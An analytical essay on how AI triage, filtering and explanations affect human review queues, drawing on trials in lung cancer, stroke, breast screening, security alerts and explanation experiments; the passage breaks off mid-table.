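LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts in England, did follow the patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff. On randomly chosen days, the AI alerted the radiology department to X-rays it classified as abnormal so that staff could report those first, and on the other days it sent no alerts. On all days, staff could see the AI's findings while writing their reports, so the trial isolated the effect of priority.

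| Median time from X-ray | Without AI priority | With AI priority |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

There was a significant difference in the time to the report, but not in the time to CT, the time to diagnosis or the stage of the cancers at diagnosis. Interim results had looked more hopeful, as reflected in AuntMinnie's headline *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*. The final result for CT is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% faster to 2% slower. The interval for time to diagnosis, based on 558 cancers, still includes improvements of up to 17%, or about eight days.

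The likely reason is that the main delay was the wait for a CT rather than for the X-ray report. Patients in England typically waited 15 days for a chest CT in April 2025, so a report that arrives 13 hours earlier mostly lets the patient join the CT queue 13 hours earlier. Only 172 patients in the trial had a CT on the same day as their X-ray, 88 with AI priority and 84 without.

In an earlier trial, reported in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported X-rays on the spot and could also send patients straight to a same-day CT. The LungIMPACT paper gives that trial's median time to diagnosis as 32 days, against 63 with routine reporting. The trial had only 49 cancers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that faster reporting can shorten the time to diagnosis when a CT scanner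 is available.

Stroke treatment allows less time for delay. Doctors can remove a clot from a large artery in the brain in a procedure called thrombectomy, but each delay makes a good recovery less likely. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) evaluates software that looks for these clots and alerts the stroke team's phones within minutes of a scan. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched it on at different times, in a largely random order. This stepped-wedge design helps to separate the software's effect from improvements that were happening anyway. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a before-and-after comparison, which does this less well because many other things may have changed over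 the four years its 222 patients span.

In the Houston trial, treatment began 11 minutes sooner with the software (confidence interval 4 to 18 minutes). Before the software was introduced, the median time from arrival to treatment was 100 minutes. Some of the time saved may have come from the app's group messaging, which let the whole team prepare at once. The proportion of patients living independently after 90 days was 42% with the software and 32% without it, but the trial had only 243 patients and the difference was not significant. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation for such a large drop, and 11 minutes seems too small a difference to account for it. Everyone in the analysis had a thrombectomy, so the trial could not measure whether patients with other emergencies waited longer.

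### Shorter jobs and longer waits

Verdicts, explanations and AI-written drafts change how long jobs take to handle, whereas sorting alone does not. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows mathematically that the queue can grow even when the AI makes most jobs shorter, if it makes a few much longer.

The reason is W0, the wait for the item in hand, which equals half the arrival rate multiplied by the average of the squared handling times. Squaring gives long jobs extra weight. Two 30-minute jobs have the same mean as a 10-minute job and a 50-minute job, but the average of the squares is 900 for the equal pair and 1,300 for the unequal pair. A new item is more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one, and it then has longer to wait.

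Bartolucci and Vivo compare a team that does everything by hand with a team that reviews AI drafts. Each task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases the reviewer misses an error that later adds about 2 hours 20 minutes of work on average. The mean time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51 with AI. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a workplace.

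| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | about 1 hour 45 minutes | about 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, the AI lengthens the wait even though it saves nine minutes per task. Above that, the manual team is so close to its limit that the saved minutes matter more than the variation. The general condition for AI to shorten the wait, with the team's capacity set to 1, is:

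(1 + cA²) / (1 + cH²) < (τH / τA)² × (1 − λτA) / (1 − λτH)

Here λ is the arrival rate, τH and τA are the mean handling times by hand and with AI, and cH² and cA² are the variances of those times divided by their squared means. The left side, about 2.0 in the example, measures how much less predictable the AI has made the work. The right side is the largest such increase that doesn't lengthen the average wait, which is 1.6 when 0.5 tasks arrive per hour and 3.3 when 0.9 arrive.

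The paper measures the wait until someone starts a task, which makes the AI look worse than it is. With handling time included, a task takes 93 minutes from arrival to completion for both teams when half a task arrives per hour, and the manual team doesn't finish more than about a minute sooner at any arrival rate. So with these numbers the AI produces a longer queue but hardly delays finished work. The start time may still matter more to a security team if an analyst has to open an alert before disconnecting an infected computer.

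The model also predicts that even perfectly rational reviewers will check less when the queue is long. They should skip any draft whose probability of error is below θ / (κK), where θ is the loss from delaying the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly review finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, and therefore the threshold. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common and the extra work lengthens the queue. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers let through drafts that they would have checked when the queue was shorter.

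AI can let an overloaded team keep up only by reducing the total human time per task, including later corrections. With 1.1 tasks arriving per hour, the manual team in the example falls further behind every day. It would have to send at least 61% of tasks through the AI to keep up.

Sorting can't stop the backlog from growing when a team receives more items than it can complete. If 14 items an hour reach an analyst who can complete 12, flagged items still wait only about six minutes, but the backlog of unflagged items grows by two an hour. Eventually the team will discard old items unopened, including any attacks the AI missed.

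## Closing items unseen: workload, attention and missed cases

An overloaded team can use the AI's verdicts to choose which items go unseen, instead of leaving its oldest items unopened. Filtering this way can save far more time than sorting the queue, because analysts stop opening most of the items.

### Where the productivity gain comes from

Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are real attacks, and an AI flags 20 alerts, of which 16 are real. Without the AI, one in five of the alerts that analysts open is an attack. If a filter closes everything the AI didn't flag, four in five are. Analysts who take as long over each alert as before, and are as good at recognising attacks, will find four times as many per hour:

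gain = precision / base rate = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

The filter has raised the base rate of real cases among the items analysts see from 20% to 80%, an effect known as enrichment. The analysts themselves are no faster or more skilled. The gain can never exceed 1 / (base rate before filtering), so it can be much larger in queues where real cases are rare. Like the formula in the phishing trial, it does not account for the attacks that the filter closes.

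Breast screening provides a measured example. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, published the first results of MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women overall, but the rate varied enormously with the score:

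| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | about 33 minutes |

The last column uses Lång and colleagues' assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, and counts two readings for each examination that scored 10.

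### What the base rate does to judgement

The formula assumes that analysts are equally accurate at any base rate, but in visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

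In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect mainly to a shift in the decision threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. When people expect few targets, they can still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they demand stronger evidence. They therefore miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. They may also stop searching sooner.

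Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, shows how large the shift could be. Suppose the evidence from harmless items and the evidence from real cases follow two bell curves of equal width. An analyst who wants to get as many decisions right as possible should set the threshold at:

threshold = midpoint between the curves + ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

Here p is the base rate and d′ is the distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations. With d′ = 2, the analyst's errors would be:

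| Base rate | Real cases missed | Harmless items called real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 2% |
| 20% | 38% | 5% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | 5% | 38% |

The analyst's ability is the same in every row. If a filter raised the base rate fourfold, from 20% to 80%, this analyst would recognise about six times as many attacks per item opened, but would also accept more than a third of the AI's false alarms. In real queues, however, the harmless items that an AI flags tend to look suspicious, so they are harder to dismiss than the average harmless item. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Where a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm, the analyst should use a lower threshold.

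People in experiments can do about as badly as the first row suggests. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students made the miss rate even higher. If three people each have a 48.9% chance of recognising a cancerous cell, a majority vote has a 48.4% chance, and adding more people lowers it further. A second opinion is therefore a weak safeguard if both reviewers expect to find nothing.

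Feedback seems to matter because it teaches people how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people were told whether each answer was right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead counted more things as targets as targets became rarer. The students in Epping and colleagues' data missed half the cancerous cells at 10% prevalence even though they got no feedback during the main task, but they had been told the proportion in advance. Security analysts seldom hear about an attack they wrongly closed, but most of them know that their queue is full of false alarms.

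A shifted threshold may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. In *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter on their sides, a task closer to opening a folder of evidence than to glancing at a picture. They missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%, but showed no sign of giving up sooner. If analysts behave the same way, managers can't detect the problem by checking the time spent on each alert.

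### Position in the queue as a hint

Sorting makes the base rate differ between the front and the back of a queue. In the phishing trial, the base rate was 80% in the first five emails and 5% in the other 20. An analyst who works out how the queue is sorted can treat a late position as a verdict of "probably harmless", even if the screen shows none.

The MASAI researchers deliberately gave radiologists this kind of hint by showing them the risk scores. They expected fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. This is sensible as long as the scores are informative, but it makes radiologists a weaker check on the AI, because when the AI gives a cancer a low score, they are less likely to expect one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the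 AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

The order in which people work through a queue might also affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to the base rate. Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, tested this with online workers who filled small, medium and large grocery orders. The 100 workers who chose their own sequence made errors on 17% of the medium jobs they cherry-picked ahead of an older, larger one, and on 9% of other medium jobs. In a regression covering medium and large jobs, cherry-picking raised the log-odds of an error by 0.61, which increased the probability of an error by about 6.5 percentage points.

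Kagan then added worker fixed effects, which compare each worker's cherry-picked jobs only with the same worker's other jobs. The estimate dropped to 0.17 and was no longer significant. Kagan concludes that error-prone workers cherry-pick more and cherry-picking doesn't cause the errors. The estimate alone is too imprecise to settle this, since its standard error is 0.58 and only 54 workers contributed to it.

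A second experiment gives better evidence because it assigned the sequence at random. Workers who had to do the easiest grocery orders first made errors on about 8% of orders, compared with 11% both for those who had to follow order of arrival and for those who chose freely. All three groups worked at almost the same speed. The improvement was mostly among weaker workers, who may have benefited from building up to the harder orders. A manager who finds more mistakes on cherry-picked alerts therefore shouldn't assume that the sequence caused them. However, grocery orders differ greatly from triage, and these workers had to complete every order. If easy items do help weaker analysts, a filter that closes them may remove that benefit.

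### When to close an item

An item is worth closing unseen if:

p × M < R

p is the probability that the item is a real case, M is the cost of missing a real case and R is the cost of a review. If a ten-minute review costs $10 and a missed attack costs $50,000 on average, the break-even probability is 1 in 5,000. In the first section's example, 12 of the 820 emails the AI did not flag were attacks, or about 1.5%. Closing all 820 without review would be cheaper than reviewing them only if a missed attack cost less than about $680.

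An average can combine groups of items that should be handled differently. Suppose 100 of those 820 emails include ten of the attacks, and the other 720 include two. At $2,000 per missed attack, reviewing all 820 looks worthwhile based on the average, but the team would do better to review the 100 and close the rest.

The rule also assumes that a review would catch every real case. If reviewers catch only half, reviewing is worth half as much, and the break-even probability in the first example doubles to 1 in 2,500. The low-prevalence effect therefore strengthens the case for closing items, but it is also a reason to improve the reviews. In an overloaded team, ten minutes spent on an unlikely alert could have gone to a likely one, so R should include the value of whatever the analyst would have found there as well as the analyst's wages.

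*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimates the effect of closing breast screening examinations unread, using past examinations from a sample with extra cancer cases. Closing every examination with an AI score of 1 to 5 would remove 54% of the reading and 39% of the false alarms. It would also exclude 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found, and 74 of 305 interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. Radiologists hadn't caught those 74 either, so closing the examinations would not have changed the outcome for them, but it would have removed any chance of a reader catching them.

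### Auditing the closed items

A team can estimate how many real cases a filter is closing by reopening a random sample of closed items. Suppose analysts check 300 and find no real cases. If a share q of all closed items were real, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − q)^300. At q = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the team can be 95% confident that q is below about 1%. If the analysts had found one real case among the 300, this upper limit would be about 1.6%. For a sample of n items with no real cases, the limit is roughly 3/n.

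This is reassuring only if 1% is low enough. Suppose the filter closed 10,000 alerts that month, and analysts confirmed 100 attacks among the flagged ones. A clean sample of 300 would still be compatible with almost 100 missed attacks, so recall could be as low as about 50%. Showing that q is below 1 in 5,000 would take a clean sample of about 15,000, which is more alerts than the filter closed.

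Auditors may also miss rare cases. If they recognise only half of them, a clean sample of 300 puts the limit at 2% instead of 1%. Mixing known attacks into the sample would measure how many the auditors catch, and might also help them catch more. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20%, but varied the share in the test images on which workers received feedback. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images showed one than when a fifth did.

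An audit is also more efficient if the team samples more heavily just below the AI's cut-off, where missed cases are more likely, and then weights the results to match the whole set of closed items. Another check is to wait and count the missed cases that come to light later, as the MASAI researchers did.

### Fewer readings in breast screening

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each examination. With AI support, two radiologists read each examination that the AI scored 10, and one read nearly all the others. This reduced the number of second readings, but at least one radiologist still read every examination.

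Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the interval cancers that emerged over at least two years:

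| | Standard screening | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no extra false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

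AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have needed treatment.

The trial can't isolate the effect of fewer second readings, because the radiologists also saw the AI's risk scores. For examinations that scored 8 or more, they could turn on marks over suspicious areas after first viewing the images without them. They were also told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found, so the scores, marks and instructions probably account for the increase.

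A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, is consistent with this. Across studies that used AI to decide how much reading each examination needed, cancer detection hardly changed (a ratio of 1.02) and recalls fell by 11%. In two American studies that displayed AI marks during a single reading, detection was 31% higher, but the confidence interval ran from a 10% decrease to a 91% increase.

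MASAI also cannot show whether radiologists shifted their thresholds as intended, because the AI did not score the standard group's examinations. Scoring them now would let researchers compare the groups at each risk level. This may be possible, because Lång and colleagues planned to store the images for reanalysis with newer software.

### Security agents that close alerts

An October 2026 security benchmark, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI agents that close alerts without a person seeing them. It replayed four days of recorded network activity containing a staged attack and had the agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the comparison is more useful for judging ways of organising an investigation than what current models can do.

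All five common approaches missed at least 40% of the attack-related alerts. The researchers' own system, AIDA, missed 3.1%. These are the results for AIDA and two of the other approaches, partly calculated from the published rates:

| | Alerts sent to analysts | Attack-related alerts closed | Precision / base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quick investigation | 135 | 91 | 5.5 |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 106 | 122 | 5.4 |
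| AIDA | 230 | 7 | 5.3 |

AIDA scores worst of the three on the productivity formula, but it sends analysts 124 more alerts than the majority vote does, and 115 of those are attack-related, so they are well worth reviewing. Reviewing the 1,017 alerts that AIDA closed would be a much poorer use of time. Analysts would have to review about 145 alerts to find each attack-related one, which would take 24 hours at ten minutes per alert.

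The common approaches often closed an alert because a search had found nothing. One, which chose each search based on the previous result, closed 99% of attack-related alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Four of the five approaches also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before passing it to an analyst, even though closing ends the investigation.

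AIDA requires either positive evidence that an alert is harmless or a thorough enough search to justify closing it. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of attack-related alerts, the same share as the full system. The improvement in recall therefore seems to come from how that agent gathers evidence, while the other two agents mainly reduce false alarms.

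The benchmark is easier than these results suggest. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that kept only those alerts would have had perfect precision and 98% recall, slightly better than AIDA on both, though nobody could have known to choose those rules without already knowing which alerts were attack-related. AIDA also did well on a second scenario with different attacks, catching 19 of 20 attack-related alerts in a set of 337.

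Alert counts are also a poor measure of the damage. All 225 alerts came from one staged campaign, so an analyst who followed up a single alert might have uncovered the rest. But AIDA's seven misses included one of only two alerts about the intruder gaining higher privileges, which is usually far more serious than another scan of the website.

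## What an explanation adds to a bare verdict: the randomised comparisons

Items a filter lets through reach an analyst with a verdict and often an explanation. Microsoft's phishing trial could not show what the explanations contributed, because everyone who saw the agent's verdicts could also read its reasons. Other researchers have randomly assigned some people to see only verdicts and others to see verdicts with explanations. Their participants were medical students, reviewers of funding proposals and members of the public, so the results apply only indirectly to security analysts.

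### The break-even accuracy

Suppose that adding an explanation raises people's accuracy by g percentage points on items where the AI's verdict is right, and lowers it by l points on items where the verdict is wrong. If the AI is right on a share a of all items, the net effect is:

net effect on accuracy = a·g − (1 − a)·l

The explanation raises average accuracy if a is higher than the break-even point:

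break-even accuracy = l / (g + l)

In the first section's table of 100 verdicts, the explanation led the analyst to accept 72 of the 80 correct verdicts instead of 64, so g was 10 points. The analyst also accepted 13 of the 20 wrong verdicts instead of 5, so l was 40 points. The break-even accuracy is therefore 40/50, or 80%. The AI in that example was right 80% of the time, so the gains and losses cancelled. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same explanation would have raised the analyst's accuracy by five points.

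It would still have been a bad explanation, because discernment, which changes by g − l when each item has only two possible answers, would have dropped by 30 points. The better the AI, the easier it is for accuracy to rise while discernment falls. When the AI is 90% accurate, an explanation raises average accuracy as long as l is less than nine times g.

Analysts can therefore become more accurate just by deferring to the AI more often. If they are less accurate than the AI, as they were in the phishing trial, anything that makes them defer more, whether the verdict is right or wrong, will tend to move their accuracy towards the AI's. A manager who wanted only this gain could get it with less effort by accepting every verdict without review. To be worthwhile, an explanation has to do something that blind acceptance can't, such as helping analysts reject more of the wrong verdicts.

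The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, so it misses that the same increase in deference can be useful for one verdict and dangerous for the other. Suppose that explanations make analysts five percentage points more likely to accept any verdict, right or wrong, in the first section's queue of 1,000 emails. On the 820 emails with the verdict "not malicious", analysts will raise about 40 fewer false alarms and miss 0.6 more attacks. Accuracy improves, but the team is worse off if a missed attack is more than about 67 times as bad as a false alarm. On the 180 emails with the verdict "malicious", analysts will confirm 5.4 more attacks and accept 3.6 more false alarms, which most security teams would welcome.

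A break-even point measured with one AI may not hold for another, because g and l depend on how much people trust the AI. People who know that an AI is right half the time will probably treat its explanations differently from those of an AI that is nearly always right.

### Medical students and explained diagnoses

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured both g and l in an experiment with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 clinical cases and, for each one, divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. The student then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Students drew cards to determine whether they got the advice alone or with the symptoms that supported it.

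According to the abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. That puts the break-even accuracy at 4.6/8.9, or about 52%, and the net effect at +1.9 points. But the paper reports a net gain of more than 3 points, which fits the averages in its results section better:

| Average probability given to the right diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
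|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 87.4% | 14.3% | 68% |
| Verdict with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% | 71% |
| Putting 100% on the AI's diagnosis every time | 100% | 0% | 73% |

These averages give a gain of 6.3 points, a loss of 4.9 points and a break-even accuracy of 44%. The discrepancy matters little for the main result, because GPT-4o's accuracy was well above break-even either way.

The calculation in the last row of the table makes the gain from explanations less impressive. Explanations moved the students about three-fifths of the way from their score with bare verdicts to the score they would have got by copying the AI. They raised scores by making students follow the AI's advice more closely, whether it was right or wrong.

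The measure rewards overconfidence. A student who knew only that the AI is right 73% of the time should put 73% on its diagnosis, and would score about 56% on average. By putting 100% on it, the same student would score 73% without having learned anything. Some of the measured gain may therefore be extra certainty. Khanna and colleagues paid the students by a rule that penalised misplaced certainty, and a comparison using that rule would better test whether explanations improved their judgement.

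When a student's first diagnosis was right and the AI then gave a wrong one, the probability the student gave to the right diagnosis fell from about 80% to 36% after a bare verdict and to 21% after an explained one. Most of the fall came from the verdict itself, and the explanation added 14 points. When the student was wrong and the AI was right, the probability given to the right diagnosis rose from 8% to 75% with a bare verdict and to 88% with an explanation. The explanation's benefit there was also 14 points.

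Khanna and colleagues also estimated how reliable the students seemed to think the AI was. If a student gives a diagnosis probability p, and an AI with accuracy μ then names it, Bayes' rule says the new probability should be:

p·μ / (p·μ + (1 − p)·(1 − μ)/4)

The formula includes the 4 because it spreads the AI's errors evenly over the other four diagnoses. With this AI, a student who starts at 30% should go up to about 83%. A student who goes up to 95% is treating the AI as if it were right 92% of the time. By this method, students with bare verdicts behaved as if the AI's accuracy were 84% in cases where it was right and 76% in cases where it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88% and 79%. If the explanations had helped students spot bad advice, students should have trusted the AI less in the cases where it was wrong, but they trusted it more.

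Some of the students saw probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single answer, which helped somewhat when the AI was wrong. Without explanations, these students gave the right diagnosis 18% on average, compared with 10% for students who saw a single answer. With explanations, the advantage was smaller (12% compared with 7%).

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence passes a threshold, and estimate that this would create 25–40% more value than always showing them. The break-even formula supports the idea if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because the explained verdicts would then mostly be right. But the experiment did not test this rule. Analysts would soon learn that a missing explanation means a doubtful verdict, and that warning might help them more than the explanations do.

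### Screening proposals for a competition

The closest match to a triage queue is an experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the first round, screeners decide whether each proposal meets a minimum standard and should go forward. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues recruited 228 people to screen 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, sponsors or reviewers) and 156 community volunteers.

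GPT-4 recommended whether each proposal should pass or fail. Evaluators worked without AI, with the bare recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, chosen at random, and saw a random selection of proposals. Together they made 3,002 decisions, about 13 per person and 63 per proposal.

The researchers have published several versions of their findings since 2024. The experiment stayed the same, but the conclusion became much less favourable to explanations.

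The 2024 version focused on whether people followed the AI. Evaluators with either kind of recommendation were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than evaluators without AI. Explanations made no significant difference when the AI recommended a pass, or a fail on a factual criterion. But when it recommended a fail on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed it 12 points more often if they saw its reasons. Experts and volunteers responded similarly. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* summarised these results by calling the explained version "particularly effective". The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, but that is not evidence that they made better decisions.

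*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) also compared decision quality. Evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations included explanations. But those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw bare verdicts, even though they followed the AI more.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the latest version of their study, Lane and colleagues now find that bare recommendations improved decision quality and explained ones did not. Explanations made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more proposals that should have gone forward. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the same version, adds that evaluators with explanations also let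 through fewer weak proposals. It puts agreement with the AI at roughly 75% for both kinds of recommendation, compared with 54% for people who couldn't see them. The similar totals suggest that explanations affected which recommendations people accepted more than how often they agreed with the AI.

This is good evidence that the explanations did not help, but weaker evidence that they made decisions worse overall. Bare verdicts can show a significant improvement and explained ones no significant improvement even when the two groups differ very little. The 2025 version found no quality advantage for explanations, but did not report that they lowered quality overall. The rise in wrongly rejected proposals is more worrying, because an average can hide a specific kind of error.

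The study measures errors against the judgement of a panel of four experts, so a "wrongly rejected" proposal is one that the panel would have advanced. Nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded. If a volunteer rejected a proposal because of a flaw that the panel missed, the rejection still counts as a mistake. The same difficulty arises in queues of grant or job applications, whereas security teams can often establish whether an email was malicious by investigating it.

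The small number of proposals is also a limitation. The AI can have wrongly rejected only some of the 48, and the harmful effect depends on how convincing its reasons were for those few. Testing whether other explanations have the same effect would require more proposals, because adding evaluators would only give a more precise estimate of how people react to these ones.

In the 2024 version, evaluators who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had an explanation. This is encouraging, as the explanation may have given them something to check. But Lane and colleagues did not randomise how much people clicked, and evaluators who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find support for their view.

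Rejecting a proposal resembles closing an alert, because the item then gets no further attention. If explanations have the same effect in a security queue, the danger is greatest for verdicts of "not malicious", which the phishing trial's analysts already accepted too readily. Fraud screening may be different, because rejecting an application is the cautious choice. Explanations that make people readier to reject could help them stop more fraud, though they would also turn away more honest applicants.

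### More right verdicts followed, no more wrong ones caught

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* separates the two halves of the break-even formula especially clearly. In it, 240 members of the public in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, each judged whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the model would be right 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

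| | Bare verdict | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Adding an explanation produced a gain of 4.7 points when the verdict was right and a loss of 2.3 points when it was wrong. Only the gain was statistically significant. The net effect is about +2.9 points, and the break-even accuracy is 33%.

The researchers tested whether explanations had a different effect on following right verdicts than on following wrong ones. They found no significant difference, and they warn against concluding that explanations helped people to follow the AI selectively. The rates in the table imply a rise in discernment from about 10 points to 12, but chance could easily produce a change that small. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement, because only a quarter of the verdicts were wrong and these came from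 16 listings.

Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI verdict. The four groups averaged between 62% and 67% accuracy, compared with 75% for the AI. Participants overruled 30.5% of its verdicts, and in about two-thirds of those cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The groups differed in a second way. Half the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while the others also saw one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications. When these two agreed, showing them had a striking effect:

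| Listings where the two assessments agreed | Overall verdict only | Both assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 37.5% | 25.0% |

The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, but participants still trusted it more when they did. Showing assessments that agreed raised participants' accuracy by 3.8 points, because g was 9.2 and l was 12.5, and the AI's accuracy was therefore above the break-even level of 58%. Discernment fell by about three points. Showing assessments that disagreed made almost no difference.

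Triage products could produce the same effect. An explanation might list findings that an email's sender, links and wording all look harmless. If a single model made all three assessments, they could all rest on the same mistaken assumption, yet an analyst may count them as three independent reasons to think the email is safe. But the experiment's design limits what it shows, because in a real product agreement between assessments might be a sign of accuracy, and analysts would then be right to take it into account.

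People gain little by deferring to an AI that is only slightly more accurate than they are, as an older experiment illustrates. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 members of the public make predictions about real people from short lists of facts. Half predicted whether a person earned a high income, with an AI that was right about 84% of the time. The other half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, with an AI that was right about 69% of the time.

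Verdicts significantly improved predictions about income but not about reoffending. People working alone were right about 64% of the time on the reoffending task, and always following the verdict would have raised this by only about five percentage points. Adding an explanation, a simple rule that accounted for the verdict, made no significant difference to accuracy on either task. People had some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but explanations did not significantly improve it.

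### What the meta-analyses compare

Most of these experiments are too small to detect a slight benefit. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 people in each group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. In the largest meta-analysis of the question, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations. A simple two-group experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably.

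Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people classified items and researchers measured how many they got right. Each effect is a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. I² is the share of the variation between results that chance cannot explain.

| Explained verdicts compared with | Results included | Effect | 95% confidence interval | I² |
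|---|---|---|---|---|
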